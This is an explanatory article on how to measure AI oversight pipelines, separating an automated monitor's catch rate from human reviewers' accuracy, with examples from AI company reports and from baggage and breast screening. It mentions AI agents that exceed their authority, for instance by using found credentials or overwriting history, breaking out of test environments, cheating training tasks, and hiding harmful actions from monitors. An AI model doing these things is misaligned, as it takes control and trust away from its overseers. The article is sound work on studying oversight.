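# Separating monitor performance from human reviewer performance in AI oversight pipelines

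## How a monitor and a human reviewer share the work

An AI oversight pipeline is a procedure for finding and stopping harmful behaviour by an AI system. Software called the monitor does the first screening, scoring items or flagging them for attention. It can be a set of rules, a small classifier or a second AI model that reads what the first one wrote or did. Human reviewers make some or all of the final judgements about items and decide whether to act on them. The pipeline also includes a rule for combining the monitor's and reviewers' decisions.

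AI companies use oversight pipelines to monitor AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a policy paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual form. A separate AI model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. The work is split this way mostly because of scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical because decisions come too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. A monitor can keep up, but when harm is rare, most of what it flags is harmless, so someone has to sort the flags.

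Human reviewers worked with automated monitors long before language models existed. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automated factories, aircraft flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an alarm system alerts an operator who looks at the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. Older work often uses "monitor" for the person, as that title does, and so does some recent work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of an AI system. It divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, with warning systems as an optional aid. When the monitor is software, it does most of the monitoring and leaves the other three steps to the person.

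### From an item to a decision

The monitor checks items, each of which may be a single answer, one tool call (a command through which an agent acts on other software) or the transcript of a whole task. It scores how suspicious each item looks and flags those that score above a threshold. Unflagged items pass, while flagged items go to a human reviewer or into a queue from which a reviewer may pick them. The reviewer upholds or dismisses the flag, and based on that decision somebody blocks the action, undoes it, investigates it or lets it stand.

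Moving a monitor's threshold changes how it performs but not how well it can tell harmful from harmless. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that sometimes leak information. At one threshold, the probe catches 82% of the leaking tool calls and flags 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. At a stricter threshold, meant for halting an agent outright, those figures fall to 21% and 0.1%. Which threshold is better depends on what happens after a flag, and so partly on the human reviewer. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives an alarm its own best balance of detections and false alarms, but in Sorkin and Woods' model this does not give the best performance for alarm and operator together.

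The reviewer's workload also depends on whether they read single flagged calls or every episode that contains one. The probe's nominal rate is 5% per call, so reading only the flagged calls is a light load. But because an episode has many calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, and a reviewer working by episode would have to read all of those.

Whether oversight can prevent harm also depends on when it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But most review of company agents happens offline, after the agent has acted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome, since a checkpoint after an irreversible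 step can only document it. In an offline pipeline, "stopping" a harmful action therefore means discovering it in time to limit the damage.

Working pipelines also tend to have more than two stages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one in its February 2026 risk report. For more than 90% of its employees, an AI supervisor ran on at least a tenth of the code edits and commands produced by the company's coding agent, and it flagged on the order of 10,000 items a week. A smaller model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, a tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries along with about 20 full transcripts. By August about 50 transcripts a week were reaching manual review, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's next report. Anthropic had tested the supervisor on 187 synthetic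 transcripts of subtle attacks, of which it flagged 91%, but had not tested the filter between the supervisor and the researcher. So at most 91% of those attacks could have reached a person, and the actual share is unknown.

### The basic measures

Four fractions describe how well a monitor performs. For example, suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false alarms and 1,089 flags in all.

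| Measure | Fraction | Monitor in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (also recall, sensitivity or hit rate) | harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False alarm rate | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items | 999 ÷ 99,900 = 1% |
| Precision (also positive predictive value) | harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged | 90 ÷ 1,089 ≈ 8% |
| Base rate | harmful items ÷ all items | 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1% |

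The miss rate is one minus the catch rate, which makes it 10% here. The same fractions apply to the reviewer, with "upheld" in place of "flagged", and to the whole pipeline, with "stopped".

Readers new to these measures usually stumble over the precision. A monitor that catches nine harmful actions in ten and errs on only one harmless action in a hundred sounds reliable, and yet eleven of every twelve flags it raises are false. The reason is that the 1% applies to a group almost a thousand times larger. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, and

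precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 10% of all actions were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same monitor would have a precision of 91%. Precision depends on how common harm is, so a figure from a test set carries over to real use only if harm is equally common in both. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* has a higher false alarm rate than the monitor in the example and a lower catch rate (31 of 38 leaks), but 24% of its flags are real. This is possible because leaks were much more common in its test episodes than harmful actions are in the example. The probe's false alarm rate, catch rate and precision together imply that about 2% of calls were leaks, provided the false alarm rate was similar across all the harmless calls.

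Real base rates can be far lower than 0.1%. After several incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. A Claude model, not a person, reviewed those, and the search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An incident can span several transcripts, so four in 9.2 million is not strictly a precision, but it suggests how few real incidents a very large set of flags may contain.

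### Three ways to join the two judgements

The fractions don't specify what the reviewer sees or what the reviewer's verdict can change. Breast screening has tried more ways of dividing the work than AI oversight has. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of thirteen publications, sorts the uses of AI into three families. The AI can decide how many people, if any, will read an examination, annotate the image while people keep full authority, or serve as a second, independent reader. Oversight of AI systems has close counterparts to all three.

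In a gate, only flagged items reach the reviewer, who can dismiss the flag. The company pipelines described above work this way. The reviewer can correct false alarms but never sees harmful items that the monitor passed over, or that it never scored because it read only a sample. A gate therefore cannot catch a larger share of the harm than its monitor does, and it catches less each time the reviewer dismisses a real flag.

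When the monitor acts as an adviser, the reviewer sees every item together with the monitor's output and can correct both kinds of error, by dismissing a false flag or by acting on an item the monitor missed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied a similar workflow, in which AI read each mammogram first, followed by a full human review of every case. This arrangement takes more labour. In the example, the reviewer would have to read 100,000 actions instead of 1,089, about 92 times as many. A reviewer who knows what the monitor concluded may also rely on it and leave its errors uncorrected.

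In a parallel check, the monitor and the reviewer judge separately and either can stop an item. Each can catch what the other missed, but neither can cancel the other's false alarms, so these add up. Screening programmes reduce this problem with a rule for disagreements. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluated two workflows in which AI could replace the second of two human readers. In one, the AI's reading counted whenever it agreed with the first reader's; in the other, it counted only when both saw no reason to recall the woman for further tests. Any disagreement went to a second human. This keeps most of the benefit of separate judgements and lets someone remove a false alarm, but it requires an extra reading whenever the first two conflict.

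People can't check everything AI agents do in parallel with a monitor, for the same reason they can't review everything with the monitor as an adviser, but they can check a small part of the traffic. Anthropic has people audit a small subset of the use of its coding agent alongside the automated monitoring, and employees report odd behaviour they come across in their own work. These channels are few and patchy, but they are the only way for a person in a gated system to find something the monitor did not flag.

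### One total, two different pipelines

Suppose the 1,089 flags go to a reviewer in a gate, who has time to look at each one and upholds 70% of the real flags. The pipeline then stops 63 of the 100 harmful actions (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63). Of the 37 that get through, the monitor missed 10 and the reviewer dismissed the other 27.

The reviewer also reduces the number of harmless actions that are blocked. If the monitor could block actions by itself, it would block 999 harmless ones. A reviewer who wrongly upheld one false alarm in twenty would leave about 50 of them blocked, raising precision from 8% for the monitor alone to 56% (63 of 113) for the whole pipeline. But the reviewer would also release 27 harmful actions that the monitor had caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrongly blocked action.

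With the two rates swapped, a monitor that catches 70% of harmful actions and a reviewer who upholds 90% of the real flags also stop 63 out of 100.

| Out of 100 harmful actions | Monitor 90%, reviewer 70% | Monitor 70%, reviewer 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 63 | 63 |
| Missed because the monitor raised no flag | 10 | 30 |
| Missed because the reviewer dismissed the flag | 27 | 7 |
| Stopped if the reviewer upheld every real flag | 90 | 70 |
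| Stopped if the monitor flagged every harmful action | 70 | 90 |

A company that knew only the total could not tell which column described its pipeline, so it would not know whether to spend money on the monitor or the reviewers. With the 90% monitor, better training or clearer guidelines could help reviewers catch up to 27 more actions, while a perfect monitor would add only 7, assuming the reviewer still upheld 70% of its flags. With the 70% monitor, improving the reviewers could add at most 7, while a perfect monitor would add 27.

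Both kinds of miss occur in practice, sometimes in the same pipeline. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the environments in which its models train, partly to find tasks that a model can pass by cheating. In August 2026 the company disclosed that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long, and that other flawed environments had escaped detection altogether. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help when reviewers are wrong to dismiss one but won't help when no monitor flags the environment. Anthropic did not say how many environments were missed in each way.

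GovAI finds that outsiders cannot judge from the published figures how well offline monitoring works as a whole. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only blatant cases. GovAI asks companies to publish separately the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

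In the example, those numbers would be 90% and 70%, or 70% and 90%, and the two columns would be easy to tell apart. Real pipelines are harder to analyze because the reviewer's 70% comes only from items the monitor flagged. It might be quite different for the 10 items the monitor didn't flag, with another monitor, or without one. The problem is to work out how much of a pipeline's success or failure is due to the monitor, how much to the reviewer, and how much to how each affects the other.

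## Measuring the monitor on its own

Suppose the company in the running example has read all 1,089 flags and recorded a correct verdict on each. It found that 90 of the flagged actions were harmful, so the monitor's precision is 8%. The company can't calculate the monitor's catch rate from these records, because nobody has counted the harmful actions among the 98,911 that the monitor let pass, and there could be 10 or 10,000 of them.

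*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no statistical method can give a useful upper limit on the harm among unflagged items from labels on flagged items alone. If every unflagged item were harmful, the method would still receive the same data and return the same limit. To be valid in that case, the limit must cover the entire unflagged pool, which makes it useless when fewer items are harmful. A tighter limit requires labels on some unflagged items.

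The other measures are easier to get. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that a random sample of flags is enough to estimate precision. The paper examines an EU law that requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. It also shows why plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor substitute for the catch rate. A simple keyword filter built for the paper classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

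The false alarm rate is also easy to estimate when harm is rare, because almost all traffic is harmless. In the example, the monitor flags 1.09% of all actions, which is close to its true false alarm rate of 1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) relies on this when it sets a monitor's threshold from scores on harmless traffic alone. The catch rate is harder to estimate.

### Verification bias

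People sometimes check a few unflagged items, but far fewer than flagged ones. Pooling the two groups makes the monitor look better than it is. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving the definitive test only to patients with a positive first result overstates the first test's catch rate.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent 400, so their 5 cancers represent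 about 50. The 75 with abnormal scans represent 100, so their 50 cancers represent about 67. The corrected catch rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that patients who had a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who did not. It also depends heavily on those five cases. The corrected catch rate would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because none of its few verified negatives had the disease. One case of the disease among them would have cut the rate to 70%.

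Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares harm in coding sessions where users approved each action with harm in sessions where a classifier did, but both groups include only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged. The comparison leaves out any harm the pipeline missed, so it is fair only if the pipeline misses similar amounts in each group.

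### When the reviewer supplies the labels

So far, this section has assumed that the verdicts are correct. In a working pipeline, they usually come from the same reviewers whose performance is also in question, so the reviewers' mistakes can raise or lower the monitor's measured performance.

The reviewer in the earlier example upholds 70% of real flags and 5% of false ones. The log therefore shows 113 upheld flags out of 1,089, a precision of 10%, which is close to the true 8%. But it records 27 real catches as false alarms and 50 false alarms as catches. Engineers who retrained the monitor on this log would teach it to stop flagging 27 actions it had correctly flagged.

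Reviewer errors distort the catch rate much more. Suppose the same reviewer checked all the unflagged actions with the same error rates. They would find 7 of the monitor's 10 misses but also wrongly label 5% of the 98,901 harmless actions, about 4,945, as harmful. The monitor would then appear to have caught 113 of 5,065 harmful actions, or 2%, when it really caught 90%. An audit of unflagged actions therefore needs a second, more careful review of every apparent miss.

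That second look removes the false misses but does not recover the real misses the reviewer overlooked. If careful checking also removes the 50 false catches, 63 catches and 7 misses remain. The resulting catch rate of 90% is correct only because the reviewer overlooked the same share of harm in both groups. If the reviewer had found only 35% of the harm when no flag prompted them, the monitor's catch rate would have appeared to be 95%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical methods, lists an imperfect reference standard as a separate source of bias.

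### Labelled test sets

One remedy is to run the monitor on items whose status is already known and count what it catches, which requires no verdict from the pipeline's reviewer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that precision and F1, a common score that combines precision with the catch rate, do not carry over from a test set to real traffic, where harm is much rarer. The catch rate can carry over, but only if the test cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Anthropic warns of one of its own results that a miss rate on synthetic attacks should not be read as the miss rate on real traffic.

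Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives separate test results for each stage of a monitor. Claude Code, a coding agent, normally asks its user to approve commands. In auto mode, a classifier model decides instead, before the action runs. Routine actions such as reading files skip this check. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

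The model first answers only yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it chooses to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict stands. The two passes determine whether the action goes ahead, with no person involved.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. In the overeager cases, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for instance by using a credential it found.

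| | False alarm rate, real tool calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The bottom row shows that the classifier misses about one overeager action in six, and comparing it with the top row shows where the misses occur. The filter stops 93.4% of the overeager actions and 83% remain stopped at the end, so the second stage releases about 11% of the overeager actions that reach it. It also releases about 95% of the false alarms. Roughly 10 of the 17 percentage points of misses come from the second stage, so a perfect first filter could remove at most the other 7 or so. Anthropic looked at the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger correctly but had treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example,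 it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as consent to overwrite the project's history.

These figures are based on 52 cases. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% is not a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs. The difference between the stages is five or six actions. The second stage can only release actions, so it cannot lower the miss rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

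The monitor missed 5.7% of the synthetic data theft cases. This estimate is fairly precise because the set is large, and it lies below the whole interval for the real cases. A company that had tested only on synthetic data theft would have thought its monitor about three times better at catching overeager behaviour than it was. The 52 real cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or something flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. The table covers only the software. To compare it with people, Anthropic later showed a planted dangerous command to 1,053 paid testers.

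### Random audits of unflagged items

The direct way to look for real misses is to draw unflagged items at random, label them, and scale up the result. But a clean sample proves little. If a share *p* of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance that *n* random picks are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* (the "rule of three"), the largest share compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no harmful items.

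Suppose the company checks 2,000 of its 98,911 unflagged actions and finds no harm. The limit is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, which amounts to about 148 possible misses across the unflagged pool. Even if all 90 flagged cases are confirmed, the catch rate could be as low as 90 ÷ (90 + 148), or 38%. The 0.15% limit is higher than the 0.1% base rate of harm among all actions, so it provides little information about how the harm divides between flagged and unflagged actions.

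The audit is also likely to find no misses. If the pool contains 10, a sample of 2,000 will include none of them about 82% of the time. Each sampled action represents about 49 in the pool, so finding one miss raises the estimate from 0 to 49, and no sample can produce the correct estimate of 10. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show (2021)*, a critique of how lawyers use such samples when searching for evidence, concludes that even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

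To show that the monitor catches at least 80% of harmful actions, the company would have to check about 13,000 unflagged actions, twelve times its number of flags, and find no harmful ones. With 10 misses in the pool, an audit that large would find at least one about three times in four, and the company would then need an even larger sample. Choosing items more cleverly does not entirely avoid this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit valid in all circumstances must read on the order of *N* ÷ *m* unflagged items to rule out *m* misses in a pool of *N*. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each item and labels every flagged item too. Their main results also assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor recognises only 70% of harmful actions, the 148 possible misses become about 212.

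*Beyond Simulations (2026)* applied the rule of three to a mental health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations and confirmed that six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six, so the study put the rate of complete failures at no more than 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, of all conversations. But zero failures in six is compatible with the chatbot missing up to 39% of the conversations that involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

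Courts have used audits of this kind to check large searches for evidence, and one design separates the software's misses from the reviewers' errors. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018), a US court order, sets rules for searches where software excludes some documents and people review the rest. An expert reads 500 documents that reviewers judged relevant, 500 that reviewers dismissed and 2,000 that the software excluded, mixed together without showing which group each came from. Scaling up each sample gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the reviewers found (*F*), the reviewers dismissed (*D*) and the software excluded (*U*). The estimated recall for the whole process is *F* ÷ (*F* + *D* + *U*).

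The monitor's own catch rate uses the same three numbers and is (*F* + *D*) ÷ (*F* + *D* + *U*). A real flag counts as a catch even if the reviewer dismissed it. In the running example, *F* is 63, *D* is 27 and *U* is 10. The expert would probably find about 14 of the 27 wrong dismissals in a sample of 500, enough for a rough estimate, but would probably find none of the 10 misses in a sample of 2,000.

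### Audits weighted towards high scores

Most monitors produce a score, and misses are more likely just below the threshold than near zero, so an audit can sample more heavily near the threshold and correct for it afterwards. Wei and colleagues recommend sorting the unflagged items into bins by score, labelling a random sample from each bin, and weighting each bin's result by its size. Poor scores waste labelling effort but don't bias the estimate, because people still supply the labels and the weighting corrects for uneven sampling. In their simulation on the toxic comments, the best settings needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, and the worst saved none.

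Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, go further by also sampling unevenly within each bin. Each item's chance of selection depends on a score that predicts errors, and each error found is weighted in inverse proportion to that chance. They measured efficiency by the reduction in the mean squared error of the estimated error rate. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. On a set of credit defaults, it was only 1.4 times as efficient. On a small breast cancer dataset, where the scores pointed the wrong way, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bins removed the loss. They do not prove a gain for badly misleading scores.

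In the running example, suppose 2,000 of the unflagged actions score just below the threshold and contain 8 of the 10 misses. The company splits its 2,000 checks evenly between this band and the other 96,911 actions. It should find about 4 misses in the band and, having checked half of it, estimate a total of 8 there, which is far more informative than a random audit that finds nothing. But the other actions get only 1,000 checks, and finding no misses among them would still allow for about 290, compared with 148 for the whole pool under the random audit. Weighting improves the estimate if the scores are informative, but it weakens the guarantee if they are not. Harmful actions that an agent hides well enough to score near zero are in the group that the weighted audit checks at the lowest rate.

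### A second source of reports

People also discover harmful actions independently of the monitor, such as through a user's complaint or a deleted file. The share of these that the monitor had flagged estimates its catch rate, and this can take much less work than an audit because every case is a real harmful action. If the monitor flagged all of 10 such cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%; if it flagged all of 100, the limit falls to 3%. The calculation requires the cases to be a random sample of all harmful actions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that this excludes cases found by reviewing flags and cases people picked because of what the monitor did with them.

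OpenAI has used employees' reports in this way. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company's monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and others that they had not reported. By March 2026, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did in a task. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, examined each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and sent suspicious cases to people. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity.

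The agreement with employees matters, since a monitor that missed what staff could see for themselves would be a poor one. But GovAI's caution applies, because the cases employees notice are probably the easy ones. Employees notice when an agent deletes the wrong files or openly tries to get around an access restriction, but they are much less likely to notice a small flaw in code they never read or something that happened midway through a long unattended task. Suppose that 40 of 100 harmful actions are blatant and 60 are subtle, and that the monitor catches all the blatant ones and half the subtle ones. Its catch rate is 70%, but if employees report 10 cases, all blatant, it will have flagged all 10.

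OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic, and said that doing so would take more targeted tests. Random audits alone would require a lot of reading. If the total was 20 million trajectories, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 unflagged ones and find no misses to rule out 1,000 missed cases.

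## Measuring the reviewer on their own

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how carefully they judge. Someone who approves 97% of an AI agent's requests may be approving them with little scrutiny, or may be judging carefully in a job where 97% of requests are harmless. In the running example, the reviewer upholds 113 of the 1,089 flags, dismisses the other 90%, and stops 63 of the 90 harmful actions. A reviewer who made no mistakes would dismiss 92% of the flags. Someone who upheld 113 flags at random would also dismiss 90%, but would stop only about 9 of the harmful actions.

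Override rates can still expose a reviewer who has stopped checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, proposes comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes errors isn't really reviewing. More than nine in ten flags in the example are false, so a reviewer who upheld them all would stand out at once, but the one who chose at random would not.

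To measure skill, someone has to give the reviewer items with known answers and work out both their catch rate and their false alarm rate. The catch rate is not enough by itself, because reviewers can raise it just by objecting more often. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis on airport screeners, explains the standard remedy. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones from their readiness to object. The usual measure of ability is

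*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The reviewer in the example catches 70% with a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives a *d′* of about 2.2. A colleague who also catches 70% but stops 20% of harmless items has a *d′* of about 1.4. And if the first reviewer became readier to object, they could catch 86% of the harm while stopping 14% of the harmless items, with the same *d′* of 2.2. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless items vary equally in how suspicious they look. Several studies have found that this is not true of X-ray images, so Buser recommends a version that lets harmful items vary more.

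### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have the most developed method of testing reviewers on the job. In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the threat. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the threat; otherwise, staff search the bag. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate on these images falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

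The largest study of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025) by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, who analysed 1,199,838 inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from luck in which images each one saw. They randomly split each screener's images into two comparable halves and checked how closely the two catch rates agreed across screeners, repeating the split 10,000 times.

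A longer test is more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is a common minimum for sorting people into rough groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, and a reliability above 0.9 is preferable. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many images. In the first half-year, the airport would have needed 93 images per screener for 0.7 and 357 for 0.9.

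These numbers hold only if the images are hard enough. About a hundred images were enough while the average catch rate was below 90%. The number needed rose with the average, and by the last half-year a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images and 0.9 took 728, more than any screener had seen. Random error had fallen over the four years, but almost every screener was now scoring near the top, so there was little difference between them left to measure.

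Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had found the same problem earlier, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, when they compared screeners' catch rates on odd and even days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners with easy images, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 hold baggage screeners with harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Reliability can be low even when screeners are good. If every reviewer at a company caught 95% of harmful items, a test would not rank them reliably but could still estimate the team's catch rate well.

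Buser and colleagues then checked whether the scores predicted success with real objects. They used 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners, in which people working for the airport tried to get weapons, fake bombs or other prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those with higher scores on inserted images did better. Each additional standard deviation in score raised the odds of success by a little under half, enough to raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of the inserted images than of the real objects. Scores on inserted images can therefore help identify the better screeners, but they overstate how many real threats those screeners would find.

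How hard the item was to see affected detection more than which screener was looking. In the study's statistical model, an average screener would detect a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. The airport's quality team reassessed each test's difficulty already knowing the result, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, a reviewer's catch rate means little without a description of the cases they reviewed.

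The cabin system can't measure false alarms reliably, because a screener who objects to a bag that contains no fictional threat may have found a real prohibited item. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the share of such alarms ranged from 0% for one cabin screener to 19% for another, so two screeners with the same catch rate could perform very differently. The hold baggage system avoids the problem by also inserting complete images of harmless bags. Tests of people who review AI output need harmless cases too, and Ghanem recommends matching them to the flawed ones.

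### How many seeded cases a test needs

Suppose the company in the running example mixes 30 seeded harmful actions into the reviewer's queue and the reviewer catches 21. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. This rules out the 90% catch rate from the earlier comparison of two pipelines, so the company would know its reviewer was missing a substantial share of the real flags. But 30 seeded actions are too few to distinguish a 70% catch rate from an 80% one, or to show that a new training course had helped.

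| Seeded cases caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 210 of 300 | 70% | 65% to 75% |

If three reviewers share the 30 cases equally, the top row applies to each of them. The company could then learn something about the team but very little about any one reviewer. The airport screeners each saw an average of 345 inserted images in half a year, which is possible only because they look at so many bags.

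### What can spoil the measurement

Seeded cases may look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 inserted images from their airport. The screeners saw visual flaws in 24% of the images and implausible scenes in 26%, and 34% had at least one of the two. For example, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and a gun lay on top of a purse too small to hide it. Screeners may learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. If a reviewer caught every case in the unrealistic 34% and 70% of the rest, they would score about 80%. Planted faults in AI transcripts could have the same weakness, for example if their style differs from the surrounding code.

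Cases can also become too easy when reviewers have seen them before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so screeners could see the same ones many times. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in catch rates came from better screening and how much from memory. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

A harder problem is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an early experiment in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of artificial bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Across this literature, miss rates rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare. The main reason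 is that people become less ready to report a target. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The analysis found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. But few of the experiments tested target rates below 1%, where much of AI oversight takes place.

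The effect also appears in ordinary clinical work. In a hospital study reported in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a breast screening service's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, so that the researchers could compare the two settings. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite this study as evidence that trained radiologists are more likely to miss cancer when it is rare.

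Rare kinds of target are hard to find even when targets in general are common. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in bags. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Game players have less at stake than baggage screeners, but reviewers with a good average catch rate on common faults could still have a poor one on a form of sabotage they almost never see.

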